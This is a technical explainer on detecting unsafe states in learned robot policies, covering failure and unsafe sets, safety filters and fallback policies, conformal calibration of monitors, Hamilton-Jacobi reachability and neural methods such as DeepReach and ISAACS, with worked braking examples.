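# Detecting unsafe states in learned robot policies with reachability analysis and safety filters

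## Failure states, unsafe states, monitors and filters

Detecting unsafe states means recognising that a working robot is heading for a failure it will soon be unable to avoid. For example, a car may be rolling towards a wall too fast to stop, or a robot arm may be holding an open bag at an angle where the contents will spill whatever the arm does next. In both cases the failure hasn't happened yet, and a camera image may look normal. Detection has become more important because engineers increasingly use neural networks to control robots. These networks learn their behaviour from data, and their reactions to new situations are hard to predict. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, computes the states from which failure is unavoidable. A safety filter uses the result to override the network before the robot reaches one of those states. Other methods don't use a model of the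 robot's motion and instead look for signs of trouble in the network's outputs or in the scene in front of the camera.

### States, actions and learned policies

The *state* of a robot is a collection of variables that suffices to describe the robot and its surroundings and to predict what they will do. This is the definition that Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give in their review of the field. For the small car that serves as the running example of Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, five numbers are enough: two for the position and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn. An *action* is whatever the robot can set at each control cycle. This car can set its forward acceleration, up to 1 metre per second squared either way, and its angular acceleration. The *dynamics* are the rule that leads from one state to the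 next,

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), d(t)),

where s is the state, a the action and d a disturbance that covers wind, worn motors and the errors of the model itself. An *observation* is what the sensors deliver, for instance a camera image. It usually contains less than the state. A single image does not show how fast the car is moving, or what stands behind the next corner.

A *policy* is a rule that turns observations into actions, and the *task policy* is the learned one that does the robot's job. Engineers train it mainly by imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, a network learns to reproduce the actions of human operators in recorded demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the network tries out actions, mostly in simulation, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. A *vision-language-action (VLA) policy* is a large pretrained network, adapted to robot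 data, that maps camera images and a written instruction to actions. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, counts VLA policies among the most capable for manipulation but notes how sensitive they remain to the shape and position of objects, to lighting and to the phrasing of the instruction.

Such a policy gives no warning of its own, because it outputs a motor command in the same format whether the image is familiar or not. Some networks also output a confidence value, but this can mislead. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that classifiers often assign high confidence to wrong answers on inputs that are *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning unlike their training data. Errors also compound, because each action changes what the camera sees next. A slight mistake takes the robot to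 a state slightly less like the demonstrations, where the next mistake is likely to be larger.

Variation in a policy's actions is not a reliable sign of failure either. Many recent policies draw their actions at random from a learned distribution, so they may pass an obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in the next. In a simulated pushing task, Agia found that this variation was a poor way to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, because actions could vary widely in both. Agia writes that failures can come "abruptly and without clear warning".

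### The failure set, the unsafe set and the closed-loop unsafe set

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall on a road too narrow to steer around it. The car's state consists of its distance to the wall and its speed. The *failure set* contains the states that are themselves failures, which here are the states where the car is touching the wall. Designers choose this set, and it need not involve a collision. For an aircraft on the ground, it may be every position off the runway, and for a robot arm, it may be every state in which a bag has spilled.

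Suppose the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 metres per second squared. The car then needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, or 10 metres at 10 metres per second. If it is 8 metres from the wall at that speed, it has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. This state belongs to the *unsafe set*, the states from which the robot will enter the failure set whatever it does. At 20 metres per second, the unsafe set extends to 40 metres from the wall, so it depends on speed as well as position.

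Now suppose the task policy has only learned to brake gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared. It needs 20 metres to stop from the same 10 metres per second. At 15 metres from the wall, this policy will crash if left alone, but full braking would stop the car with 5 metres to spare. This state is outside the unsafe set but inside the policy's *closed-loop unsafe set*, the set of states from which this particular policy enters the failure set. ("Closed loop" means that each action changes the next observation, which determines the next action.) The closed-loop unsafe set always contains the unsafe set. The states in the closed-loop unsafe set but outside the unsafe set are those where an intervention can still rescue the robot.

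In control engineering, a *backward reachable tube* is the set of states that lead into the failure set within a given time. Computing it for the best possible actions gives the unsafe set, and computing it for one fixed controller gives the closed-loop unsafe set. If the time limit is too short, the tube misses some unsafe states. For example, the car at 8 metres hits the wall after about 1.1 seconds of full braking, so a one-second tube leaves that state out.

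The unsafe set also depends on what the designer assumes about disturbances. If a wet road might reduce braking to 4 metres per second squared, a cautious designer has to place the boundary at 12.5 metres instead of 10. Hsu and colleagues distinguish robust guarantees, which hold for every disturbance within stated bounds, from probabilistic ones, which tolerate a small chance of failure. They consider probabilistic guarantees adequate for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car in traffic.

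Everything outside the unsafe set forms the largest possible *safe set*. Wang and colleagues call a set safe if it contains no failure state and if, from every state in it, some sequence of actions keeps the robot inside it. Many smaller sets also meet these conditions. A robot that stands still in a free spot is in one of them, but it does no work. The practical difficulty is finding a safe set large enough for the robot to do its task. To find one, reachability analysis computes a *safety value function* that is negative exactly on the unsafe set.

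### Component errors and system-level failures

A fault in one part of a robot is different from a failure of the whole robot. Sinha and colleagues contrast a delivery drone, whose software has separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, with a household arm whose single network maps images to actions. An engineer can compare the drone's estimated position with its true one, but the arm's network produces no intermediate estimate to check. For both designs, they argue for judging how competently the whole robot acts over time, and treating a module's accuracy as only one influence on that competence.

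The size of a component's error does not reliably indicate whether the whole system will fail. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) describes an experiment in which a simulated Cessna taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle of its heading relative to it, and a short formula turns the two estimates into a steering command. The component error is the difference between the estimates and the true values, and the system-level failure is leaving the runway. From some starting states, the aircraft stayed on the runway even though the network's error was large enough to count as an anomaly, while from others it ran off even though the error was small. Doubling the threshold at which an error counted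 as anomalous did not remove the mismatch.

The feedback loop probably explains this. A large error in the middle of the runway does little harm if later images correct it, while a small error that always points the same way may be enough to cause a failure near the edge. Comparing several networks did not help much either. Gupta and colleagues trained five versions of the estimator and treated disagreement among them as an anomaly. In some states the five agreed on a wrong estimate, and in others they disagreed although the aircraft was in no danger.

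Unusual inputs, likewise, do not always lead to failure. In one of Agia's simulated tasks, two mobile robots close a box, and the test runs used object sizes that the demonstrations did not cover. The policy still succeeded in 41% of these runs. Three monitors that measured how far the observations were from those in earlier successful runs flagged nearly all of these new successes as well. Correctly detecting an unusual input can therefore be useless for predicting whether the policy will fail.

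### Monitors, filters and fallback policies

A *monitor* only raises an alarm, and a human operator or another program has to react. A *safety filter* sits between the task policy and the motors, checks each proposed action, and replaces or corrects any action that would lead to an unsafe state. The *fallback policy* is the controller that takes over when the filter intervenes. In the car example, it applies full braking. Hsu and colleagues describe every filter as a combination of a check, a rule for intervening and a fallback policy. They also call the check a monitor, and the same computation can drive a warning light or form part of a filter.

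Before the filter lets the car's policy accelerate, it checks whether full braking would still stop the car in time after that action. If not, the filter brakes instead. Each accepted action therefore leads to a state from which the fallback policy still works, so the fallback remains available at every step for as long as the robot runs. This argument assumes that the robot starts in such a state and that the model predicts its motion correctly, or at least within known bounds.

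With this arrangement, the filter's designer does not need to know the task, and whoever trains the task policy does not need to build safety into it. The ideal filter described by Hsu and colleagues blocks only actions that would immediately take the robot out of the largest safe set, and does not otherwise restrict the task policy. For most real robots, nobody can compute this filter, and the available ones intervene more often than necessary or give weaker guarantees.

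If the robot's position estimate has failed, a fallback policy that relies on the same estimate will be unreliable too. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) warns that a naively executed fallback can create additional hazards. (MPC stands for model predictive control, in which the robot repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead with a model of its motion.) The paper proposes a fallback policy that uses only measurements that remain reliable, and it restricts the robot's normal operation so that the robot can always reach a safe resting state. For a drone, one such state is standing on the ground with zero velocity, where it can switch off its motors without crashing.

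An alarm can be correct but come too late to be useful. If a monitor raises an alarm when the car is 8 metres from the wall, no fallback policy can help. Agia says that his monitors aim to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. Detection rates alone therefore do not show whether an alarm leaves time to act.

### Three sources of an alarm

An alarm can be based on a model of the robot's motion. Reachability analysis uses such a model to directly address the decisive question of whether any action can still prevent the failure. It requires a description of the state, the dynamics and the failure set, and its result is only as accurate as that description.

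A monitor can also use the policy's own outputs. Many policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the beginning and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. Agia measures how much the overlapping parts differ and treats erratic changes as a sign of failure. This method requires no model of the motion, but it misses failures in which the policy steadily carries out a wrong plan, such as putting an object down in the wrong place.

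In such cases, a monitor can use the meaning of the scene. It can send the video so far and a description of the task to a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, with a prompt about whether the robot is making progress. A language model can also flag misleading objects, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard. In Agia's tests, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for a robot that has stalled but too slow for one about to collide.

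### Conformal calibration

Most monitors and learned filters produce a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a chosen threshold. In what follows, a higher score means more danger. A *miss* is a dangerous case that the system accepts, and a *false alarm* is a safe case that it flags. *Conformal calibration* bounds the probability of one of these errors by setting the threshold from the scores of held-out cases, which were not used to build the score.

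To bound the miss rate, one collects n dangerous cases and sorts their scores from smallest to largest. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives the threshold as the k-th smallest score, where k is δ(n+1) rounded down and δ is the permitted miss rate. The system refuses every case whose score reaches the threshold. With 99 dangerous cases and a permitted miss rate of 5%, k is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the threshold is the fifth-smallest score. The threshold is low because the dangerous cases the system misses are those with low scores.

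The proof ranks a new dangerous case together with the 99 old ones by score. If only chance determines which of the 100 is the new one, its score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 (lowest) to 100. The system misses the new case only if its score is below the fifth-smallest old score, which puts it in ranks 1 to 5. The probability of this is at most 5 in 100.

A threshold set from the scores of n successful runs can bound the false-alarm rate. For a permitted rate α, the threshold is the kth-smallest score, where k is (1−α)(n+1) rounded up, and the alarm sounds only above it. With 99 successful runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-smallest score, and a new successful run sets off a false alarm only if its score ranks 96th to 100th among all 100.

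| | Bounding misses | Bounding false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases | 99 dangerous cases | 99 successes |
| Permitted error rate | 5% of dangerous cases accepted | 5% of successes flagged |
| Threshold | 5th-smallest score | 95th-smallest score |
| Alarm when the score | reaches or exceeds the threshold | exceeds the threshold |
| Error without a bound | false alarms | misses |

The available data determine which direction a designer can use. Successful runs are easy to collect with a policy that mostly works, and Agia calibrates on them alone, though he concedes that a guarantee of catching failures would require failed runs too. Dangerous cases are harder to collect, and Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) studied how few are needed in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. At a permitted rate of 5%, the minimum is 19 in either direction. With fewer dangerous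 cases, the rule can meet the limit only by flagging everything, and with fewer successes, only by never raising an alarm. Agia calibrated his real robot on ten successful runs, which cannot support a false-alarm bound below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

These numbers are small because the bound holds only on average over the random draw of the calibration cases and the new case together, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a worse threshold. Proving a low miss rate for one finished system takes more data, because a system that misses 7% of dangerous cases would still catch thirty out of thirty about one time in nine.

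The bound also holds for a score that cannot distinguish safe cases from dangerous ones. If the scores of both follow the same distribution, a threshold that limits misses to 5% flags about 95% of the safe cases. Luo and colleagues show that even unlimited calibration data cannot remove this trade-off, because it depends on how much the two distributions overlap. The meaning of an error rate also depends on what counts as a case. Mootz and colleagues calibrate on single actions, while Agia calibrates on whole runs. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 5% per action would produce a false alarm in nearly every run of 100 actions.

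All of this depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from the same conditions satisfy it if the designers fixed the score before seeing the calibration cases. Calibrating by day and driving at night breaks it. Robots often fail where conditions have changed, so designers have to measure how well a calibrated threshold works in use.

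The bound applies separately to each new case that is exchangeable with the calibration cases, even if the new cases depend on each other. For example, several moments from one drive resemble each other, but each can still be exchangeable with calibration cases from other drives. Misses may then come in clusters. Luo and colleagues consider this clustering a minor concern for a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, and a more serious one for a company with a large fleet.

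## Computing the states from which failure cannot be avoided

Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability analysis finds the unsafe set by assigning every state a number called the safety value. For a system with a few state variables, a computer can calculate these values almost exactly. For larger systems, engineers train neural networks to approximate the values and then need separate evidence that the approximation is rarely wrong.

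### The safety value and its recursion

The calculation represents the failure set with a *margin function* l(s), which is negative exactly when the state s is in the set. For collisions, engineers usually choose the signed distance to the nearest obstacle, which is positive outside the obstacle and negative inside it. The margin doesn't account for future motion, so it is still positive for the car that is 8 metres from the wall and can no longer stop.

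The *safety value function* V(s) is the lowest margin that the robot will meet from state s onwards if it always acts as well as possible. A negative value means that even the best actions lead into the failure set. Nobody can find this number by trying out every sequence of actions, since two possible actions over 50 steps already give more than 10¹⁵ sequences. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the standard recursion, which needs only one step at a time:

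V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

Here V(f(s, a)) is the lowest margin from the next state onwards. The maximum selects the action that makes this margin highest. The minimum then takes the lower of that value and the present margin, because a robot already in the failure set has failed even if it can leave it. Engineers call this the *safety Bellman equation*. The maximizing action is the safest one available, so the same calculation provides both a monitor (the sign of V) and a fallback policy.

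Suppose a robot at distance x from a wall moves v units closer in each step, so that x' = x − v. After each step it may hold its speed or reduce it by 1. Failure means that x is below 0, so the margin is simply x. A robot that brakes all the way from speed v covers v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 units before it stops, and it is closest to the wall at the end. Therefore

V = x − v(v + 1)/2.

At x = 5 and v = 3, the robot has not yet failed and the margin is 5. But V is 5 − 6 = −1, because even under full braking the robot moves to 2, then to 0, then to −1.

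The formula satisfies the recursion. Braking leads to distance x − v and speed v − 1, where the formula gives x − v − (v − 1)v/2, which is again x − v(v + 1)/2. Holding the speed leads to a lower value, so braking attains the maximum. For most robots nobody can guess such a formula, but we can compute V from the recursion. We start with V₀ = l, substitute it into the right-hand side to get V₁, substitute V₁ to get V₂, and continue until the values stop changing.

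| State | V₀ | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 5, v = 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| x = 6, v = 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| x = 5, v = 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

After k rounds, each entry is the lowest margin within the next k steps, so the states with negative entries form the k-step backward reachable tube.

The values can also be used to judge a single action. At x = 8 and v = 3, V is 2, so the robot is safe. If it brakes, it arrives at x = 5 with speed 2, where V is still 2. If it holds its speed, it arrives there with speed 3, where V is −1. A filter has to reject the second action even though both leave the robot 5 units from the wall. Replacing the maximum in the recursion with the action a given task policy would choose gives the closed-loop unsafe set of that policy.

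### Disturbances and continuous time

The worst-case version of the recursion also includes the disturbance d:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of min over d of V(f(s, a, d)) }.

For each action, the inner minimum finds the most harmful disturbance, and the outer maximum selects the action with the best worst case. This order lets the disturbance depend on the action just taken, but not on future actions.

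If the braking robot can slide one extra unit in each step in which it moves, stopping from speed 3 takes up to 9 units instead of 6, and the value at x = 7 falls from 1 to −2. If the disturbance could also push a stationary robot towards the wall, and the robot could not reverse, every state would be unsafe over an unlimited time. Whether a safe set exists therefore depends on the bounds on the disturbance.

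Most of the theory uses continuous time, where f gives the rate at which the state changes and V(s, t) is the lowest margin between time t and a final time T. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, write the equation as

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(s, t), l(s) − V(s, t) } = 0, with V(s, T) = l(s),

where

H(s, t) = max over a of min over d of ∇V(s, t) · f(s, a, d).

The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which the value changes with time at a fixed state. The gradient ∇V lists how much the value changes with each state variable, and its product with f is the rate at which the robot's motion changes the value. The *Hamiltonian*, H, is this rate under the best action and the worst disturbance. At T no time is left, so the value equals the present margin. The equation's full name is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality.

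The equation min{ l − V, ∂V/∂t + H } = 0 is the worst-case recursion for a very short step. Over a step of length h, the value at the next state is approximately V + h(∂V/∂t + ∇V · f). Substituting this into the recursion and subtracting V from both sides gives min{ l − V, h(∂V/∂t + H) } = 0. The factor h can be dropped because it does not affect whether the second term is zero. At every state, at least one of the two terms must be zero. If l − V is zero, the robot is at its closest to failure now. If the other term is zero, the closest approach may lie ahead, and V stays constant along the best trajectory.

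The car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared provides a check on the equation. It needs v²/10 metres to stop, so V = x − v²/10 as long as enough time remains for stopping. Under full braking, the shrinking distance lowers V at a rate of v per second, and the falling speed raises it at (v/5) × 5 = v per second, so H is zero, as the equation requires. When the car is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second, V is −2 because it needs 10 metres to stop.

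The best action in this example is an extreme one, as is often the case. If the rate of change f depends linearly on the action, so does the product ∇V · f, and its maximum lies at an end of the permitted range. Bansal and Tomlin note that most mechanical systems have this form, which lets engineers write H as an explicit formula. The resulting fallback policies brake or steer fully, which is reasonable in an emergency but not in ordinary driving.

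### What the exact guarantee assumes

If V is exact and the robot starts in a state where V is nonnegative, always taking the safest action keeps the robot out of the failure set under any permitted disturbance. This guarantee holds for the model and carries over to the real robot only under the following assumptions.

| Assumption | Effect of a violation, with the braking robot as example |
|---|---|
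| The robot knows its state | It looks up the value of another state. If its sensors report x = 6 when x is 5, at speed 3, it reads 0 instead of −1. |
| The dynamics are correct | The real robot leaves the predicted path. If the brakes have no effect in the first step, stopping from speed 3 takes 9 units instead of 6. |
| The failure set is complete | V ignores every failure that the designer left out, and the safest action may cause one, for instance when hard braking tips over a load. |
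| Actions and disturbances stay within their bounds | Weaker brakes or stronger pushes than the model allows make some states unsafe that have positive values. |
| The calculation has converged | Values are too high. After two rounds, the state x = 5, v = 3 still has the value 0. |

All five violations can make an unsafe state appear safe, and the robot receives no sign of the error. Engineers can guard against some of them by enlarging the disturbance until it covers the suspected errors, but this also enlarges the unsafe set. Feng, Sahin and colleagues did this in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) for a small racing car whose commands arrived about 50 milliseconds late. The car completed ten laps without a collision when it used the filter, but collided three times in the first lap without it. The comparison does not show how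 much allowing for disturbances contributed.

Such an allowance does not help if the failure set is incomplete. Distance to obstacles is easy to write down, but Nakamura and colleagues argue that failures such as a spilled bag are hard or impossible to specify by hand in terms of state variables. Continuous-time theory also usually assumes that f changes at a limited rate between neighbouring states, which ensures that each sequence of actions leads to exactly one trajectory. Impacts violate this assumption because they make velocity jump.

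### The cost of a grid

The classical solver stores V at regularly spaced states and applies the update to each until the values stop changing or the time horizon is covered. Gupta and colleagues used this method to compute the tube for their taxiing aircraft under its given vision-based controller. The aircraft has three state variables, two for position and one for heading. Using 101 grid points for each gives about 1 million (101³) in total.

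Each additional variable multiplies the number of cells by 101. With six variables, the table has about 10¹² cells. At four bytes per value, it takes up more than 4 terabytes, compared with 4 megabytes for three variables, and the solver has to update all of it repeatedly. Six variables are few for a robot. A drone has twelve, counting position, orientation and the corresponding speeds, and an arm with seven joints has fourteen.

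Researchers call this growth the *curse of dimensionality*. Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit of direct grid solutions at five variables. They report that attempts at seven, with a very coarse grid, quickly accumulated numerical errors. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* cites a computation for four variables that took three days. Even a small problem can be too slow to solve if the surroundings change, because a robot that discovers a new obstacle needs a new value function. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, notes that recomputing this function for every newly observed environment takes too much computation during operation.

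### DeepReach: training a network on the equation

Bansal and Tomlin replaced the table with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs a value. Its memory does not grow with a grid, but training normally requires correct answers to imitate, and for large systems nobody has them. DeepReach uses the equation itself as the teacher. At randomly sampled states and times, training penalises the amount by which the network's output violates the equation:

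loss = |V(s, T) − l(s)| + λ · |min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V }|.

The first term applies only to samples at the final time, where the correct value is known, and λ balances the two terms. Without the first term, a constant V below every margin would satisfy the equation exactly, because its derivatives and H would be zero and l − V would be positive. This solution is useless because every state would count as unsafe.

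The second term contains the network's derivatives, so these must be accurate too. Common networks use piecewise linear units, whose slope is constant on each piece and jumps between pieces. DeepReach uses sine functions instead. Training begins at the final time and gradually extends the sampled interval backwards, so that the known values spread to earlier times, much as they do over the rounds of the recursion.

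The main test was a pursuit between two vehicles that both travel at 0.75 metres per second. The pursuer tries to come within 0.25 metres of the evader within one second, and the equation treats the pursuer's steering as the disturbance. The problem has three variables when described by relative position and heading, and its solution is known almost exactly. After 16 hours of training on one graphics processor, DeepReach placed 0.43% of the volume on the wrong side of the boundary. Networks that used one of three more common types of unit had squared errors about ten times as large.

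Bansal and Tomlin then described the same pursuit using the separate positions and headings of both vehicles, which gives six variables. Training took 17 hours and the accuracy barely changed. The six-variable problem has the same solution as the three-variable one in a different notation, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that the method can handle more variables. A harder test had one pursuer, two evaders and nine variables. Engineers had usually handled such cases by computing a tube for each pair of vehicles and merging the tubes, which overlooks states in which one evader can dodge the pursuer only by hitting the other. DeepReach found such states, and in a simulation started from one of them, the pursuer forced the two evaders to collide. The largest problem, two cars passing a stranded vehicle, had ten variables and took 25 hours.

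No exact solution exists for comparison on the two larger problems. Bansal and Tomlin state that the network's inevitable errors make theoretical guarantees difficult. They do not expect the method to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general, but they suspect that the value functions of many robots have a simpler structure than one would expect from the number of variables.

Later work has identified several limitations of DeepReach. According to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), it needs too much data when the dynamics and constraints are complex. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) studies tasks in which a robot must reach a goal as well as avoid failure, and its application is spacecraft docking. In these tasks, the training signal almost disappears over most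 of the state space, and errors at short horizons grow at long horizons. DeepReach also needs an explicit formula for the Hamiltonian. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) removes this requirement by numerically solving the game between action and disturbance during training.

The loss also penalises positive and negative violations of the equation equally, which is a more serious defect for safety. *ConDR* (2026) explains that a positive violation pushes the learned value above the true one, making unsafe states appear safe, while a negative violation only enlarges the learned unsafe set. Its method therefore trains the network towards a function that lies below the true value. This target is cautious by construction, but the trained network can still deviate from it.

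Derajić obtains a limited guarantee from the form of the network. V can never exceed the current margin, l(s), so he writes V as l(s) minus a nonnegative correction, and the network learns only the correction. For the braking robot, the correction is v(v + 1)/2. Even a badly trained network cannot mark the inside of a known obstacle as safe, though it can still underestimate the braking distance.

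### Learning the value from trial and error

Reinforcement learning can estimate V from simulated experience, without a formula for the dynamics. But its usual algorithms maximise a sum of rewards over time, whereas safety depends on the single worst moment. Replacing the sum with a minimum causes a problem, because the update is then not a contraction over an unlimited horizon (*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

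An update is a *contraction* if it always brings two different guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeating it then leads to the same result from any starting point. The safety recursion is not a contraction. For example, if all margins lie above −10, the update leaves the constant guesses −10 and −20 unchanged. The calculation from V₀ = l avoids such false solutions because it approaches the true solution from above, but a network starts with arbitrary values and could get stuck at a false solution.

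Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The *discounted safety Bellman equation* is

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

Discounting can be read as a probability 1 − γ that the run ends at the current step, in which case only the present margin counts. Each update now multiplies the difference between any two guesses at the values by at most γ, so there is only one solution. Fisac and colleagues compared the values found by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates a value for every pair of state and action, with analytic and numerical solutions. They then learned safe sets and controllers for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

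Discounting can only raise the computed value, because the equation mixes in the present margin, which is never lower than the true value. For the braking robot at x = 5 and v = 3, the true value is −1. The equation gives −0.90 with γ = 0.99, −0.05 with γ = 0.9, and +0.81 with γ = 0.8, which classifies the state as safe even though the robot cannot avoid failure. The further ahead the failure lies, the more weight the present margin receives. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) states that any link between reachability and reinforcement learning must preserve the meaning of the computed sets. Engineers raise γ towards 1 during training, which reduces the error but also weakens the contraction.

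Learning is also slow because each update passes information back by only one step. Until information about a crash reaches the earlier states, the network learns from its own wrong estimates. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a random number of steps. Its update takes the worst margin observed over those steps and also includes the network's estimate for what follows, with a probability that falls as the number of steps grows. In the paper's main setting, the number of steps averages 100 before it is capped.

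Chen and colleagues applied the method to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, to predict falls and collisions under a fixed walking policy. The method located the boundary of the safe set and estimated the margins more accurately than one-step updates did. The comparison used recorded runs of limited length, so they had to assume that a robot still upright at the end of a run would have stayed upright. They concede that this assumption may bias the labels.

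### Training against an adversary

The worst-case recursion also requires the most harmful disturbance at every state. Random disturbances in simulation are a poor substitute because a long series of harmful ones rarely occurs by chance. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) trains a second policy, the adversary, to produce the disturbances. In simulated games between the two policies, the controller is trained to keep the lowest margin high and the adversary is trained to push it down. A third network learns the safety value from these games.

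Such training can go in circles, because the controller may forget its earlier defences as it adapts to each new weakness the adversary finds. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac therefore play different controllers and adversaries against each other and keep a leaderboard of the results. *MAGICS* (2024) models how each network's training depends on the others and proves that its training method converges locally, meaning from a starting point close enough to a solution. Neither the leaderboard nor local convergence ensures that the adversary has found the worst disturbance. If the adversary is weak, the controller looks better than it is and the learned values are too high.

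For this reason, ISAACS does not rely on the learned value during operation. Before the robot carries out an action from the task policy, the filter simulates the escape that the learned controller would attempt if it took over immediately afterwards. The filter then checks for collisions in a region around the simulated path that covers all deviations that disturbances within the assumed bounds could cause.

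### Bounding the error of a learned tube

Another way to deal with an untrustworthy network is to measure its errors by sampling, an approach Lin and Bansal (2023) developed for learned tubes in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. In its simplest form, one draws a random state to which the network assigns a positive value, simulates the robot from that state under the learned controller, and records whether the robot enters the failure set.

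Suppose N independently drawn states all pass this test. If more than a share ε of such states led to failure, the probability of N passes in a row would be below (1 − ε)ᴺ. Feng and colleagues use this kind of certificate with ε = 1% and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. By the formula, that requires 2,292 runs without a failure. The main attraction of the approach is that this number does not depend on how many state variables the robot has.

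Usually some runs fail. One can then add a safety margin by accepting only states whose learned value exceeds a threshold δ. *Scenario optimisation* sets δ to the highest learned value among the starting states of the failing runs, which is the lowest threshold that excludes them all. This choice is misleading only if states with values above δ that lead to failure make up more than a share ε of the sampled region. All N draws must then have missed these states, which again has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. Because ε is a share of the whole sampled region, the failure rate among the accepted states can be higher than ε. If only half of the region exceeds δ, that rate may be as high as 2ε.

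*Conformal prediction* gives a bound for the same threshold using the ranking argument from conformal calibration. A new state can exceed δ and fail only if its learned value is higher than that of every failing state among the N earlier ones. If all draws are exchangeable, this has probability at most 1/(N + 1), or about 0.04% for 2,292 runs. This figure is an average over all possible sets of test runs. The 1% from scenario optimisation is larger because it holds for all but one in ten billion such sets.

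Both bounds apply to states sampled at random, usually uniformly from a chosen region, but a robot doesn't visit states uniformly. A filter leaves the task policy in control until the robot nears the boundary of the unsafe set, where a learned value is most likely to have the wrong sign. A region of errors that fills half a percent of the volume may lie directly on the robot's usual route.

The test runs also use the same dynamics and failure set as the training, so they can't reveal an error in either. They need a specific disturbance, often the learned adversary, and a robot that survives it might not survive a more effective one. The bounds also don't limit false alarms. A network that accepts only a tiny, obviously harmless set of states passes easily, so one also has to check how much of the state space the certificate covers.

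### How large a system the newer methods reach

Feng and colleagues report this coverage, and their results are among the most informative about size. Their method works backwards through time in separate windows, freezing each window's networks before training the next. To find the safest action, it simulates the next state with each motor at its highest and lowest settings and compares the learned values. It does the same for the disturbance. This requires no derivatives of the network, and the policies learn by imitating these choices instead of training against each other while both change.

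In one test, a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables had to fly through a gate while staying within strict speed limits. The comparison included ISAACS and DeepReachMPC, a successor to DeepReach that also learns from trajectories planned with model predictive control.

| Method | States called safe | States covered by the certificate | Random starts that ended safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReachMPC | 2.06% | 0% | 0.63% |
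| ISAACS | 67.67% | 0% | 0% |
| Feng and colleagues | 3.73% | 3.65% | 4.82% |

The values learned with ISAACS were positive for two thirds of the states, but its controller failed from all of them. Feng and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, using the official code for both competing methods and, they say, tuning it carefully. They attribute their own method's low success rate to gravity, which inevitably causes most random starting states to exceed the permitted vertical speed. A conventional sampling-based planner succeeded from only 2.1% of the starting states, which supports this explanation but does not show how many of the remaining states a perfect controller could have succeeded from.

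The choice of error measure matters a great deal in a ten-variable traffic problem similar to the one with the stranded vehicle. Feng and colleagues started 100,000 runs from states that were safe by construction, and 286 of them failed. The network had called every starting state safe, so the share of failing runs it had wrongly called safe was 100%. The failure rate, however, was below 0.3%, and the whole region received the 1% certificate. With a threshold fixed in advance, about 800 failures would still have been few enough for the certificate.

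The largest systems in the study had 40 and 80 state variables and consisted of one uncontrolled member influencing many controllable ones. With 80 variables, the method wrongly judged about 2.1% of the unfavourable cases to be favourable, almost the same rate as DeepReachMPC, compared with 25.6% for the reinforcement learning baseline. An exact solution is available for comparison because these systems break down into small independent parts. The results show that the neural networks can handle many inputs, but a robot whose joints all affect each other is a harder problem at the same size.

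Derajić handles 13 state variables with a different method, which replaces the grid solver with a search over short sequences of extreme actions. A network is then trained on the values from the search and penalized for violating the equation.

Networks can also take an image instead of a list of state variables. For simulated racing at up to 10 metres per second, Feng and colleagues used a 128 × 128-pixel map of the surroundings, or more than 16,000 inputs, and trained on 20 tracks. In 50 trials, the filtered car had no collisions on either those tracks or unfamiliar ones, whereas the same controller without the filter collided in about half of the trials. The reachability problem was easier than the number of pixels suggests, because the car's motion had only a few degrees of freedom.

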